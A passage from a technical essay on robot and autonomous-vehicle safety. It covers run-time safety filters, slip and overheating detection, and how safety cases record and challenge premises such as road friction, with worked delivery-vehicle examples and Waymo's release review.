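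This check covers only the machine's current state. Fisac and colleagues also derive a stronger one, based on their proof that the model can be wrong in places as long as d stays within its range along one complete contour of V between zero and the current value. The safe controller can then stop the machine from crossing that contour. But calculating the necessary probabilities is practical for only about 25 points at a time, so the experiments checked only the current state.

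The team tested the framework on small quadrotors learning to fly up and down between a floor and a ceiling 2.8 m above it. In one flight the learned controller began with all its weights at zero, so the vehicle dropped, but it never crashed. The safe controller stopped its fall near the floor with full thrust and kept intervening until, after about 40 seconds, the learned controller could climb by itself.

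In another flight, the software recalculated the safe set from the first 10 seconds of data and made it too large. The quadrotor then measured errors close to the edge of the new range, and the safe controller repeatedly kept it away from the floor. After 20 seconds of data, the software produced a smaller set and normal flight resumed. This flight shows why revisions to a safe set need their own check. *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* (Rai, Meier and Shih, 2020) also starts with a conservative safe set and revises it as the robot learns about its own motion.

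In the last experiment, the team switched on a fan that the model did not include. With the check on λ, the quadrotor detected the discrepancy and stayed out of the airflow near the floor. Without it, the vehicle hit the ground several times.

The demonstration is convincing, but the conditions suited the method. Motion-capture cameras supplied the vehicle's position, and the fan blew harder closer to the floor, so the quadrotor encountered a weak disturbance before a strong one. The theory requires d to change gradually like this from one state to the next, so the edge of an ice patch would be a much harder test.

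A filter can also be designed to handle a false premise without detecting it. In *LEAP-CBF* (2026), a Unitree Go2 had to avoid a small drone. Training assumed that the drone would hold its heading and speed, but in the hardware test it kept turning towards the robot at random. The paper's filter, which is trained against adversarial disturbances, had the highest safety rate. A standard reachability filter, which calculates a safe set like the one above, came second and collided in one of the encounters shown.

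### Checking a plan before the robot moves

A robot arm can often wait while software checks its plan. Johansson, Lindmark and colleagues (2025), in *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty*, use that time to simulate what might go wrong if an object's mass and friction are uncertain. In their simulated task, one arm picks up a box and hands it to another. The check has these steps:

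1. Simulate the whole task once with the best guesses, a mass of 0.25 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.5.
2. At every moment, calculate how close the grip is to slipping and the motors are to their torque limits.
3. Pick out the critical transitions, the moments that come closest to failure. Here they were the lift and the moment just after the handover, when the second arm stops the box from dropping.
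4. Re-simulate only those moments, for a single time step each, with 48 × 48 combinations of mass and friction.
5. Average the results, giving likelier combinations more weight, and allow the task only if every average is below 0.75.

The measure in step 2 is an inverse factor of safety. For the grip, it is the friction used divided by the peak friction, averaged over the contact points, so 1 means the box is about to slip. For the motors, it is the torque used divided by the maximum torque. The printed motor formula takes the smallest ratio among the joints, but the explanation beside it requires the largest, so a reviewer should check which one the code uses.

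With wide uncertainty, the lift scored 0.733 and passed, but the moment after the handover scored 0.781 and failed. The robot would then either switch to a fallback or make a probing action, a safe movement that reveals the unknown value. For instance, raising the box a centimetre would show its weight. Johansson and colleagues only emulated the probing action, by replacing the distribution with a narrower one centred on a mass of 0.2 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.8. The scores fell to 0.319 and 0.367, and the task passed.

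Most of that improvement would be real if a probe gave those values, but an average is a weak safety test. If 70% of the possible boxes scored 0.6 and the other 30% scored 1, the average would be 0.72, and the task would pass despite a 30% chance that the box was about to slip. The single-step re-simulation also starts from the state the nominal box would have reached, but a heavier box might already have shifted in the grip.

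The method has no fallback controller yet, and it needs a well-calibrated simulator. On the team's desktop computer, the simulation ran at 1.8 times real time, so the first step alone would take more than five seconds for a ten-second task. That delay is acceptable before a lift but far too long once the box starts to slip.

### A sudden ice patch

A vehicle at steady speed on a straight road uses hardly any grip, so its wheels turn almost the same way on ice as on dry tarmac. It could test for ice by braking briefly at 2 m/s² every two seconds. If the wheels don't slip, µ is at least about 0.2, which is just enough to take the blind bend at 10 m/s with 30 m of view. If they slip, the vehicle has to treat the road as icy and slow to 7.2 m/s before the bend.

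On ice with µ = 0.1, the distance it needs for this is

v·t + (v² − 7.2²)/(2 · 0.1 · g)

where t is the time from reaching the ice until the brakes take effect. Suppose that the software needs 0.05 s of data and 0.1 s to confirm the slip, and the brakes take another 0.15 s to respond.

| Detection method | Delay t | Distance before braking | Total distance needed before the bend |
|---|---|---|---|
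| Continuous sensor | 0.3 s | 3 m | about 28 m |
| Continuous sensor, slower confirmation | 1.0 s | 10 m | about 35 m |
| Brake test every two seconds | up to 2.3 s | up to 23 m | up to 48 m |

About 25 m of each total is braking on ice, which no sensor can shorten. If the ice begins 10 m before the bend and continues round it, the vehicle enters the bend at 9 m/s even with an instant alarm, and it then needs another 41 m to stop. The monitor with brake tests therefore replaces the premise "there is no ice" with "any ice at the bend begins at least 48 m before it", which is more plausible on a frosty morning than after a diesel spill.

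Walking robots have even less time. In *SlipSense*, Liu, Cheah and Chuah (2026) fitted a Unitree Go1 with a 65 g foot containing pressure sensors and a motion sensor. They trained a network to reproduce the signals of normal steps, so a large reproduction error suggests a slip. The robot trotted from an ordinary floor onto vinyl sprayed with lubricant (µ about 0.1). In the 30 smallest slips that each method detected, the foot had moved an average of 24 mm with the new sensor and 81 mm with a method based on estimated foot speed. A sliding foot that accelerates at 2 m/s² covers these distances in 0.15 s and 0.28 s, so the new sensor would detect the slip a little over a tenth of a second sooner.

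The detector classified 85.9% of steps correctly, compared with 69.3% for the older method, but it still got about one step in seven wrong. Its alarm threshold is set so that about one in 200 normal 50-millisecond windows exceeds it. If the software checked 500 overlapping windows a second, that would average 2.5 false alarms per second of ground contact, though they would tend to come in bursts. The decision rule therefore can't be to stop at the first alarm. Liu and colleagues have not yet connected the detector to a walking controller.

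*SafeMind* (2026) connects slip detection to control. On a polished epoxy floor, its controller for the Unitree A1 and ANYmal-C robots became more cautious when it detected tiny slips or shiny patches, and it broke safety limits less often than the controllers it was compared with. This evidence is encouraging but limited to one kind of floor and 20 trials per method, each lasting at most 90 seconds.

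Slip is also better to monitor than estimated friction. In *Walking on Roofs* (2026), a robot slipped on roof tiles even where the measured friction should have been enough. Its controller pushed off the same way on every slope, and its feet often slid off the edges of tiles even with no incline.

### A fallback that works on ice

Braking depends on friction, so it is a less reliable fallback when the road is slipperier than assumed. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) tested fallbacks for a car that detects a patch of black ice (µ = 0.25) only when it drives onto it. At 10 m/s, every method with a single fallback, whether braking or changing lanes in a fixed direction, failed in at least 14% of trials. A method that could choose among stopping, changing lanes to either side and continuing had no failures. Steering also needs grip, but a car can sometimes steer around an obstacle when it can't stop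 in time.

The driving system in *AutoAgent0* (2026) brakes conservatively when no planned path passes the safety check, but the paper acknowledges that this braking does not carry the same assurance as a checked manoeuvre. If no safe option remains, a filter can still reduce the damage. *FAITH* (2026) demonstrated this on a Unitree G1 robot, which fell away from a protected area when it could not stay upright, though the team collected no safety statistics on hardware.

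### Heat gives more warning

The loaded Go2 that overheated after 19 minutes had warmed by an average of 3.4 °C per minute. Warming slows as a motor gets hotter, so an alarm at 80 °C should come at least 100 seconds before shutdown at 86 °C. At 1 m/s, the robot could walk another 100 m in that time. The temperature reading lags by about 12 s, according to Ségas and colleagues, so at this rate it is off by less than 1 °C.

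Software can detect a false premise about cooling even earlier. If the thermal model predicts 50 °C after ten minutes and the sensor reads 58 °C, the assumed load or heat loss is wrong, and the robot still has time to return home.

The usual protection is thermal derating, which lowers the torque limit as a motor heats up. For example, a rule might allow full torque up to 76 °C, then reduce the limit steadily to zero at 86 °C. Qian and colleagues point out that limiting torque suits robot arms on a fixed base, but walking robots need torque to keep their balance. If a gait needs 70% of full torque at some point in each stride, this rule would make the robot fall at about 79 °C, 7 °C before the shutdown it is meant to prevent.

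*Around the World* (2026) gives a hardware example of a protective cut-off causing a fall, although the trigger was excessive current, not heat. Its 270 g four-legged robot recovered from 24 of 30 drops and throws. In some of the six failures, an actuator shut off and stayed without torque, and the robot collapsed.

A better fallback for a hot robot is to slow down, or to walk to flat ground and lie down while it still has full torque. On a staircase, two minutes would usually be enough to finish the climb before lying down. Ségas and colleagues plan to add software that adjusts the commanded speed using predicted temperatures.

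### When the monitor shares the controller's mistake

One objection to run-time monitors is that they often rely on the same model as the controller they supervise. Suppose the controller mishandles one trip in 1,000 because of ice, and the monitor misses one in 100 of those cases. If the errors are independent, both happen on one trip in 100,000. If the controller and monitor both use a camera that can't see black ice, the rate could be close to one in 1,000. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that shared failures in sensing, models or timing can invalidate both the check on a command and the fallback.

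The humanoid fall monitor is open to this objection. According to the paper, there should be fewer failures on hardware than in simulation, assuming the real robot's dynamics lie well within the range used for domain randomisation. If the walking controller fails because that range was wrong, the monitor's predictions may be wrong too.

One response is to give the monitor independent signals. *Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing* (Oeltjen, Sobolewski and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that detects slip from the commands, a motion sensor and a laser scanner, without a tyre model or training data. The method worked on a one-tenth-scale car across several friction levels. A laser scanner can fail in fog or snow, but those failures have little to do with whether the controller's training included ice.

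Simpler models also help because a reviewer can check them. Fisac and colleagues modeled the quadrotor as a point mass, and their check detected the fan without any model of airflow. A car could likewise compare the braking it commands with the deceleration it measures. Simplicity isn't enough, though, because a one-line filter that uses µ = 0.8 is as wrong on ice as a large network trained at that value.

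A vehicle that drives more slowly depends less on the monitor. In the driving tests in *VLM-CASE* (2026), controllers with fixed limits slid out of their lane in curves at 50 km/h and above when friction was low. A controller that slowed before each curve, to a mean of 44 km/h on snow, never lost control. But it relied on detecting that the road was slippery, so a perception error could still make it fail.

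Slowing down regardless of the estimate avoids that dependence. If the delivery vehicle approaches the blind bend at 8.5 m/s instead of 10 m/s, the distance needed falls from 48 m to 30 m with brake tests, and from 28 m to 13 m with a continuous sensor. Driving the last 50 m at the lower speed adds 0.9 s to each trip.

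## Stating and challenging the premises in a safety case

Even if the delivery vehicle slows down before the blind bend, the decision to release it assumes that friction will stay above some value. A reviewer can question that value only if the developer has written it down, and it belongs in the safety case.

### Claims, evidence and assumptions

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the vehicle can stop within the road it can see". Evidence is a record that supports a claim, such as the results of braking tests. An argument explains why evidence or smaller claims are enough to establish a claim. Context specifies what the words refer to, such as the route and the type of tyre. An assumption is a statement that the argument uses without supporting it.

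Many developers draw these parts as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Each claim is a rectangle, with lines leading down to smaller claims and finally to circles that hold evidence. Assumptions are ellipses at the side and need nothing below them. A developer who states "peak friction is at least 0.3" as a claim therefore has to attach evidence to finish the diagram, but one who states it as an assumption does not.

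A safety case can't prove every premise, so it can legitimately record some as assumptions. For example, it can assume that g is 9.81 m/s² without a test. An untested assumption about friction is harder to justify, because the vehicle may crash if the assumption is false and because someone could test it.

### Where a premise can hide

A safety case can be so long that a physical premise easily ends up where reviewers don't look for one. Sivakumar (2024), in *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems*, mentions a safety case for air traffic control with more than 500 pages and about 400 supporting documents.

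A safety case can state a premise in a context note beside a claim. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a case for SimLingo, a system that drives using camera images and instructions in ordinary language. The top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, and a context note states that it runs in a driving simulator called CARLA. The note limits the claim to simulated roads. Anyone who repeats the claim without the note is also relying on CARLA's model of tyres and roads, which no claim described in the paper justifies. The simulator also influenced the choice of safety goals. Yu and colleagues included the goal of accepting safe instructions partly because a vehicle that ignores them would collect too many penalty points.

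A simulator setting can also be an unstated premise. AMLAS is a University of York method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component during development. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) describes the process as iterative, so the team can return to its data or requirements after a failed check. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapted the six AMLAS stages (scoping, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment) to reinforcement learning. At the data stage, they require any simulator to replicate real-world dynamics.

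Imrie and colleagues use the example of a small wheeled vehicle that has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. They state that the simulation package Safety-Gymnasium can capture the vehicle's dynamics perfectly, which is true by definition because the vehicle exists only in the package. But a developer who made the same claim about a real vehicle would turn every default setting, including the floor's friction, into an unvalidated premise. Imrie and colleagues leave the evidence needed for a physical robot to future work.

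The example's test plans have the same gap. The development team runs 1,000 trials, and a separate verification team runs 750 more. Both plans vary the starting positions of the vehicle and the objects, but not how the vehicle moves. The trials therefore all rely on the premise that the wheels grip as they did in training, and cannot test it.

### A safety case for a reinforcement-learning car

Sivakumar wrote a safety case for a controller on the Quanser QCar, a scale-model self-driving car. Another team had trained the controller by reinforcement learning to cross a junction without traffic lights, where it met up to three other cars driving at 0.3 to 1.5 m/s. The safety requirements include slowing down when another car is in the collision area and avoiding collisions with a success rate of at least 96%.

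The text of the safety case states one assumption, that the hazard analysis led to the right safety requirements. It mentions the controlled indoor test area as context. None of the requirements mentions floor grip or motor heat. At 1.5 m/s, a car needs about 14 cm to stop if the friction coefficient is 0.8 and 1.15 m if it is 0.1. The car would meet the requirement to start slowing down on either floor, but it might slide into the junction on the slippery one.

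The omission is partly due to the method. Sivakumar used only three AMLAS stages (scoping, requirements and deployment) because the controller was already finished. This left out the data stage, where Imrie and colleagues later placed the requirement that a simulator match reality. The thesis also calls its evidence "simulation results" but takes it from a section on hardware, so a reviewer would have to ask whether the cars were real.

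None of this matters much for model cars in a laboratory, but it would if someone used the case as a template for a full-size vehicle. Sivakumar wanted to give researchers a complete case to study, since companies seldom publish theirs.

### Looking for reasons to doubt

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, or the evidence for it, might be wrong. Engineers often phrase it as a clause beginning with "unless". In eliminative argumentation, the developer lists the defeaters of each claim and tries to eliminate them with evidence or further argument, which reviewers can challenge in turn. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types:

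- A rebutting defeater is a reason why the claim itself might be false.
- An undermining defeater is a reason why the evidence might be unreliable.
- An undercutting defeater is a reason why the claim might be false even if the evidence is sound.

Bloomfield and Rushby made the search for defeaters part of a wider method in their manifesto *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They also want each step of an argument to be deductive wherever possible, meaning that its conclusion must be true if the statements supporting it are true.

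This rule exposes hidden premises. "The vehicle stopped within 30 m in every simulated run" does not logically imply "the vehicle will stop within 30 m on the route". The developer has to add premises, such as that friction on the route is never lower than in the simulator. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) calls these additions side claims. A side claim still needs evidence, but once it is written down, a reviewer can ask for that evidence.

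A developer can't always eliminate every defeater. Under Assurance 2.0, someone has to accept the rest as residual doubts before the case is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby sort these into doubts about the logic, the evidence, and whether a valid step holds in the actual context of use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) suggests a further category for outside events the developer can't control, and proposes monitoring during operation as one way to manage them.

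### Is peak friction at least 0.3?

Suppose the developer wants to release the delivery vehicle on days above 5 °C without snow, with a speed limit of 11 m/s at the blind bend. The reaction time of 0.5 s, the 30 m of visible road and the 59 wet-weather braking tests come from the earlier example, and the other details are also invented. The relevant part of the safety case looks like this:

- Claim: the vehicle can stop within the 30 m of road it can see.
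- Argument: it travels 5.5 m during the reaction time and 20.6 m while braking if µ is 0.3, or 26.1 m in total.
- Premise, stated as a claim: peak friction is at least 0.3 in the ODD.
- Evidence: 59 braking tests along the route on wet days.
- Context: the route, the weather limits and the model of tyre.

The argument also needs claims about the reaction time, the view and the brakes, each with its own evidence.

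The **rebutting defeater** is that friction is below 0.3 somewhere on the route. This is true, because the lowest test result was 0.27. The developer finds that this test took place on a painted crossing and that the other 58 results were 0.32 or higher. Deleting the low result would leave the hazard in place, so the developer limits the vehicle to 8 m/s before every painted crossing. At that speed, it needs a friction coefficient of only about 0.13 to stop within 30 m. The developer also revises the premise to exclude painted crossings.

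One undermining defeater is that the test car, which had new tyres, may have gripped the road better than the fleet will. The developer repeats the ten remaining tests that had the lowest results, using tyres worn down to the fleet's replacement limit, and the lowest result falls from 0.32 to 0.31. This answers the doubt as long as the workshop replaces tyres on time, so the safety case also needs a claim that it does, supported by maintenance records.

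An undercutting defeater is that friction may be lower in places or on days that nobody tested. All 58 results could be accurate and friction could still be below 0.3 there. By the earlier rule for tolerance bounds, the results give about 95% confidence that at most 5% of similar wet-weather cases fall below the lowest result. Spilt diesel, for example, could reduce friction to perhaps 0.15 on a day that meets the weather limits.

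The developer responds by weakening the premise. To stop in time, the vehicle needs an average friction coefficient of about 0.25 over the 24.5 m that remain after the reaction time, not 0.3 at every point. If the rest of the road provides 0.3, the vehicle can brake across almost 8 m of diesel and still stop within 30 m. (This ignores the grip it needs for steering.)

A longer spill remains unresolved. If diesel covered the whole stretch, the vehicle would still be moving at about 7 m/s when it reached the end of the visible road. Past tests can't rule out such a spill, so someone with the authority has to accept the remaining doubt or lower the speed limit. At 8.7 m/s, the vehicle could stop in time even if µ were 0.15 over the whole stretch.

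The safety case also needs to specify an observation that would reopen it. If the anti-lock brakes activate on a level road while the vehicle is slowing at less than 2.9 m/s², the peak friction coefficient there was probably below 0.3. One such event is enough to reopen the case, but finding none in the logs is only weak evidence of higher friction unless the vehicles braked hard enough to activate the anti-lock brakes on a road that slippery.

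### Defeaters in published safety cases

Developers who rely only on imagination to find defeaters may keep finding the same kinds. For *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) searched two decades of literature for published examples. Many papers contained parts of a safety case but no defeaters. The final sample was six safety arguments from ten papers, including the team's own work on small drones. Two researchers independently sorted the defeaters, and the team agreed on seven categories. The examples in this table apply those categories to the delivery vehicle and the Go2 robot.

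| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Logical fallacy | The robot completed ten-minute walks, so it won't overheat on a half-hour patrol |
| Context | The sun heats the robot's motors in the yard |
| Validity of evidence | The braking tests used new tyres |
| Requirements | "The vehicle will decelerate" sets no stopping distance |
| Structure of the system | The controller and the ice monitor share one camera |
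| Adversarial action | Someone pours oil on the bend |
| Uncertainty | Nobody has measured friction on the route in winter |

The mistake about patrol length closely resembles one of the team's own examples, in which someone infers from two one-minute flights that a drone's battery will last eight minutes.

The taxonomy is useful as a checklist, but six arguments are too few to show which kinds of defeater are most common. The categories also overlap, since a diesel spill could count as context or as uncertainty. Gohar and colleagues applied the taxonomy to a new safety case for a system that authorises drone flights, but left user studies to future work. They also warn that fixed categories could discourage people from thinking of new problems.

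### A card for each defeater

A list of defeaters is of limited use if nobody can later tell who raised each one, why, and what happened to it. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard form for this information. They reviewed 46 papers, derived 16 criteria for good documentation and grouped the fields under six questions. A shortened card for the diesel spill might look like this:

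| Part of the card | Entry |
|---|---|
| Metadata | Friction-03, version 1, status: open |
| What? | Challenges the claim that friction averages at least 0.25 over the braking distance |
| Why? | None of the tests included a spill; with µ = 0.15 throughout, the vehicle reaches the end of its view at 7 m/s |
| Who? | A tyre engineer and a reviewer from outside the project |
| When? | During operation, after a spill, in any season |
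| Where? | The blind bend; speed planner and brakes |
| How? | Lower the limit to 8.7 m/s or accept the risk; log anti-lock activations; friction below 0.15 remains a risk |

The full form also has fields for the assumptions behind the defeater and the reliability of the proposed remedy. One reason for using separate cards is that all this would make the main diagram hard to read.

Gohar and colleagues tried the cards on a drone's collision-avoidance system and on a molecular program, in which engineers encode logic in DNA. They also published twelve more cards from seven systems. According to the paper, several defeaters in the literature amounted to little more than "Unless it doesn't work", and the card's questions prompt the writer to explain how the failure would happen.

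The drone card shows how this helps a reviewer. It describes sensors that disagree when something partly blocks the view or clutters the radar signal, but the proposed remedy is to keep the camera from pointing near the sun. A reviewer who compares the two entries can see that the remedy addresses glare but not radar clutter. The card itself lists the failure of several sensors as a remaining risk.

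So far, the evidence for the cards comes from their designers, who have not yet studied whether the cards help other teams find more defeaters or make better decisions. Filling in the cards also takes time that a small team may not have.

### What the standards require

Standards give developers a reason to do this work, though they differ in how directly they address assumptions. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case, lists the topics it must cover, and requires developers to monitor whether its claims still hold after release. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards in road vehicles that arise when nothing is broken, such as braking too late on a slippery road, and requires developers to identify the conditions that could trigger such behaviour. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, extends safety engineering to AI components in road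 vehicles and requires an argument that they are safe enough.

NASA-STD-7009, revised in 2024, deals most directly with simulation. It has teams rate a simulation's credibility on several factors, including the origin of its input data and the uncertainty of its results. A friction value copied from an old project would get a poor rating for its origin, even if the simulator calculated everything else accurately.

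The EU's 2022 regulation on automated driving requires manufacturers to show that any simulation they use as evidence is credible, partly by comparing it with physical tests. UN guidelines for validating automated driving describe a similar credibility assessment.

None of these documents can supply the friction value for a particular delivery route. AMLAS also takes the whole system's safety requirements as given, so the overall safety case has to justify them. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Verification of the learned model* acknowledges that developers find it hard to specify and verify the assumptions they need about the environment. Compliance can therefore show that someone considered friction, but a reviewer still has to judge whether the value they assumed is justified.

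### The charge of confirmation bias

Critics object that people who write a safety case want to prove the product is safe, so they tend to collect favourable evidence and overlook the rest. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) accepts that safety cases are vulnerable to this bias and that it has contributed to severe accidents.

The standard example of an unchallenged premise is the safety case for Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people who prepared the safety case widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown successfully for about 30 years. They therefore missed the danger of fuel igniting on hot pipework, which a careful safety case should have revealed.

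People other than the developers can write the challenge. In the example by Imrie and colleagues, the developers don't see the verification team's plan. In the developers' 1,000 trials, the vehicle appeared to meet all its requirements. The verification team then ran 250 trials in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle. It reached its goal in 57.6% of them, below the required 60%, and spent an average of 23.5 time steps in unsafe zones, above the limit of 20.

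This supports using a separate team, but it also shows that two teams can miss the same problems. With 250 trials, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so neither 57.6% nor the developers' 60.2% is enough to show whether the true success rate is above or below 60%. Both teams also compared average time in unsafe zones with a limit meant for every mission. As with average stopping distance, an acceptable average can hide many missions that break the limit. Because both teams used the same simulator, neither could have discovered a wrong friction value.

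An outsider might catch another error in the printed formal check. The paper numbers a collision as state 2 and reaching the goal as state 3, but the formula requires state 2 with a probability of at least 60%, which literally means that the vehicle must crash in most missions. This is presumably a labelling slip, since the reported results make sense.

Another reply is to record doubts, called defeaters, as well as supporting evidence. Diemert and colleagues cite several projects that used defeaters specifically to counter confirmation bias. But a developer can fill a case with trivial defeaters and leave out the serious ones. Gohar and colleagues call this "defeater hacking" and acknowledge that their cards don't prevent it.

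Outside review offers some protection, because a reviewer with no stake in the release can add the missing defeaters. But the Nimrod project had an independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave criticised that adviser's work too. To review the friction premise effectively, a reviewer would need time to read the test logs, access to the simulator settings and permission to ask for new braking tests.

### Whether confidence scores help

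Some researchers want to replace general impressions of a safety case with a number. Their methods assign a degree of belief to each piece of evidence and combine these values up the argument to the top claim. Diemert and colleagues describe one by Hobbs and Lloyd that uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities. In the friction example, the top claim depends on four smaller ones, about friction, reaction time, view and brakes. For this single step, Hobbs and Lloyd's method would need nine numbers, most of them matters of judgement: a degree of belief for each of the four smaller claims, a weight for each of the four links, and a "leakage" value. It would also need a choice between requiring all four claims or any one of them.

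The result can also depend on how the developer divides the argument. If a developer is 90% confident that friction is sufficient along the whole route, a simple multiplication rule uses 0.9. If the developer splits the same route into ten stretches, assigns 0.9 to each and treats them as independent, the rule gives 0.35. A reviewer would have to notice that 0.9 describes the whole route in the first case and a single stretch in the second.

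A simpler score is the fraction of listed defeaters that the developer has resolved. With one of the three friction defeaters still open, the score is two out of three. Adding ten trivial defeaters and resolving them all would raise it to twelve out of thirteen, although the diesel spill would be just as dangerous. Researchers also disagree about whether resolving a defeater should raise confidence. Some argue that it only restores confidence to its level before anyone raised the doubt, while others give credit for the additional scrutiny.

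The available evidence doesn't favour the numerical methods. Diemert and colleagues report that Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce published examples of such methods, mostly failed, and found some of the results implausible. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods need further validation before anyone uses them to decide whether to put a critical system into service. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also describes calculating confidence as a research topic.

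Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on real safety cases. The participants most commonly assessed confidence through review, defeaters and checklists, and they preferred qualitative methods to numerical ones. The interviewers recruited participants through their own professional contacts, so the sample may not represent the field. The participants' preference also doesn't show that qualitative judgements are accurate.

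Numbers are easier to defend when they come from data. The 95% confidence attached to the braking tests has a definite meaning, provided the tests were independent and sampled the wet days on which the vehicle will drive. Nobody has comparable data for a statement such as "we are 90% sure we have thought of every defeater".

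## Deciding on release, setting its conditions and checking them in the field

Even a carefully reviewed safety case usually still has one or two unresolved doubts by the release meeting, like the one about the diesel spill on the delivery route. The people at the meeting can refuse the release, ask for a measurement first, release the vehicle with limits, or release it in full.

### Four decisions about one vehicle

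Take a small delivery vehicle that can detect an obstacle 20 m ahead and has a reaction time of 0.5 s. Nobody has measured the friction on its route. By the stopping-distance formula, its highest safe speed depends on the lowest friction it meets:

| Lowest µ on the route | Highest speed that allows a stop in 20 m |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.8 m/s |
| 0.3 | 9.5 m/s |
| 0.6 | 12.7 m/s |

A full release would let the vehicle drive at 12.7 m/s, assuming the friction coefficient µ is at least 0.6 everywhere. Dry asphalt easily meets that condition. On packed snow with µ = 0.3, the vehicle would hit an obstacle 20 m away at about 9 m/s.

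A release with limits relies on a weaker premise. The developer finds the lowest friction coefficient (µ) that the evidence doesn't rule out, then limits the vehicle to a speed that is safe at that value. For example, a developer who can't exclude ice may set a limit of 5.8 m/s, which is safe as long as µ is at least 0.1. The most slippery ice (µ = 0.05) would require a limit of 4.2 m/s.

If the developer first runs braking tests at 3 m/s² along the route and finds no slip, it can justify a higher speed limit of 9.5 m/s under the tested conditions.

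The developer should refuse release for conditions in which the vehicle can't stop safely from any speed. On a 10% downhill slope with a friction coefficient (µ) of 0.1, gravity pulls the vehicle forwards as hard as the tyres can hold it back, so braking can't slow it. The developer has to remove that hill from the route or keep the vehicle off it whenever ice is possible.

For the loaded Go2, measuring first is nearly always sensible, because a yard trial takes one hot afternoon. A developer who wants to release it in October can't count on hot weather, but could allow patrols only in shade and up to an air temperature already covered by a trial, then raise the temperature limit the following summer.

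### What a measurement is worth

Suppose a delivery vehicle covers 60 km a day at its speed limit. At 5.8 m/s, this takes 172 minutes. Evidence that friction is at least 0.3 would raise the limit to 9.5 m/s and cut the time to 105 minutes, saving 67 minutes a day. Further evidence that friction is at least 0.6 would raise the limit to 12.7 m/s and cut the time to 79 minutes, saving less than half an hour more.

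Let the braking tests cost €3,000, an hour of vehicle time be worth €20, and the chance that the tests support 0.3 be 70%. The expected saving is

0.7 × 10 vehicles × 1.12 hours × €20 ≈ €157 a day

so the tests pay for themselves in about 19 days. If the results remain valid for a 90-day season, the expected saving is about €14,000. With only one vehicle it would be €1,400, and driving slowly would be cheaper than testing.

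This calculation assumes that the vehicles will drive at 5.8 m/s until somebody produces evidence that a higher speed is safe. If the developer would otherwise have released them at 9.5 m/s on an unvalidated premise, the tests save no time. Their benefit is the crash they might prevent, since on ice with µ = 0.1 a vehicle driving at 9.5 m/s would hit the obstacle at nearly 8 m/s. A manager who looks only at delivery times would see no benefit in the tests. A standing rule that unmeasured friction counts as 0.1 changes that incentive, because a team that wants to drive faster must then produce the evidence.

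### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo has published an unusually detailed account of how it makes such decisions, in the 2025 paper by Favarò and colleagues. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, a summary on the company's website, the review applies to software updates that affect safety, to new areas and to new vehicle models. It uses twelve criteria, which fall roughly into four groups:

| What the reviewers examine | Criteria |
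|---|---|
| Engineering | System safety; cybersecurity; verification and validation |
| Predicted driving | Collision avoidance testing; predicted collision risk; impeded progress; compliance with road rules; interactions with vulnerable road users; high-severity assessment |
| Known problems | Conservative severity estimates; risk management |
| Operation after release | Field safety |

No criterion deals specifically with friction, so a premise such as "µ is at least 0.3" has to be reviewed under several of them. Under system safety, engineers list the causes of each hazard, including cases where nothing is broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation. They estimate how likely each cause is and the worst harm it could plausibly do, then compare the result with a risk target. A slippery bend that the vehicle fails to recognise would be one such cause, but its likelihood is a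 guess if nobody has measured the friction.

Verification and validation gives each safety requirement a measurable test. Reviewers examine the risk of every requirement that has not passed its test, and track any risk above "very low".

For predicted collision risk, analysts estimate crashes per million miles at each level of severity and compare them with an adjusted human rate. The estimate combines real crashes and near misses with simulations of what might have happened. Reviewers also consider how confident they are in the difference between the two rates. Collision avoidance testing makes a similar comparison in single conflicts that other road users cause. Waymo's internal benchmark is a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the road. If the simulator gives both the vehicle and the modeled driver too much grip, the vehicle could match the benchmark in a situation where both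 would crash on the road.

The high-severity assessment covers scenarios that could cause serious injury. It includes an attempt to judge what the company has overlooked, for example from how often testing still turns up new such scenarios. If a winter of testing keeps revealing new ways to slide, more probably remain undiscovered.

The impeded progress criterion limits excessive caution by setting target rates for improper stops, slow driving and "strandings", in which staff have to retrieve the vehicle. A car that stopped at every puddle would never enter deep water, but it would do badly on this criterion.

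The two criteria for known problems are stricter than those for an ordinary bug list. Staff rate each bug by the worst harm it could plausibly cause in its context, regardless of the harm it actually caused. A risk that remains above "very low" after mitigation becomes an "escalated issue" with a deadline. Under field safety, staff watch for new risks in daily operation and can suspend part or all of the service.

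### Who decides, and against which targets

Three tiers of people share the decision. Each criterion has an owner, a technical expert who recommends its targets and writes a report on the version under review. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board approves the release and remains accountable for the whole process.

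The same three tiers set the targets before each evaluation begins. Setting them first matters because a team that has already seen a failure rate of 0.12% can usually justify a limit of 0.15%. Waymo can revise its targets between cycles, but each revision needs its own approval.

The data come from tests of the new version and from earlier versions whose behaviour the reviewers still consider relevant. A new criterion is normally for information only during a trial period, then becomes part of the formal review. Separate reviews cover whether the company's operations and incident teams are ready.

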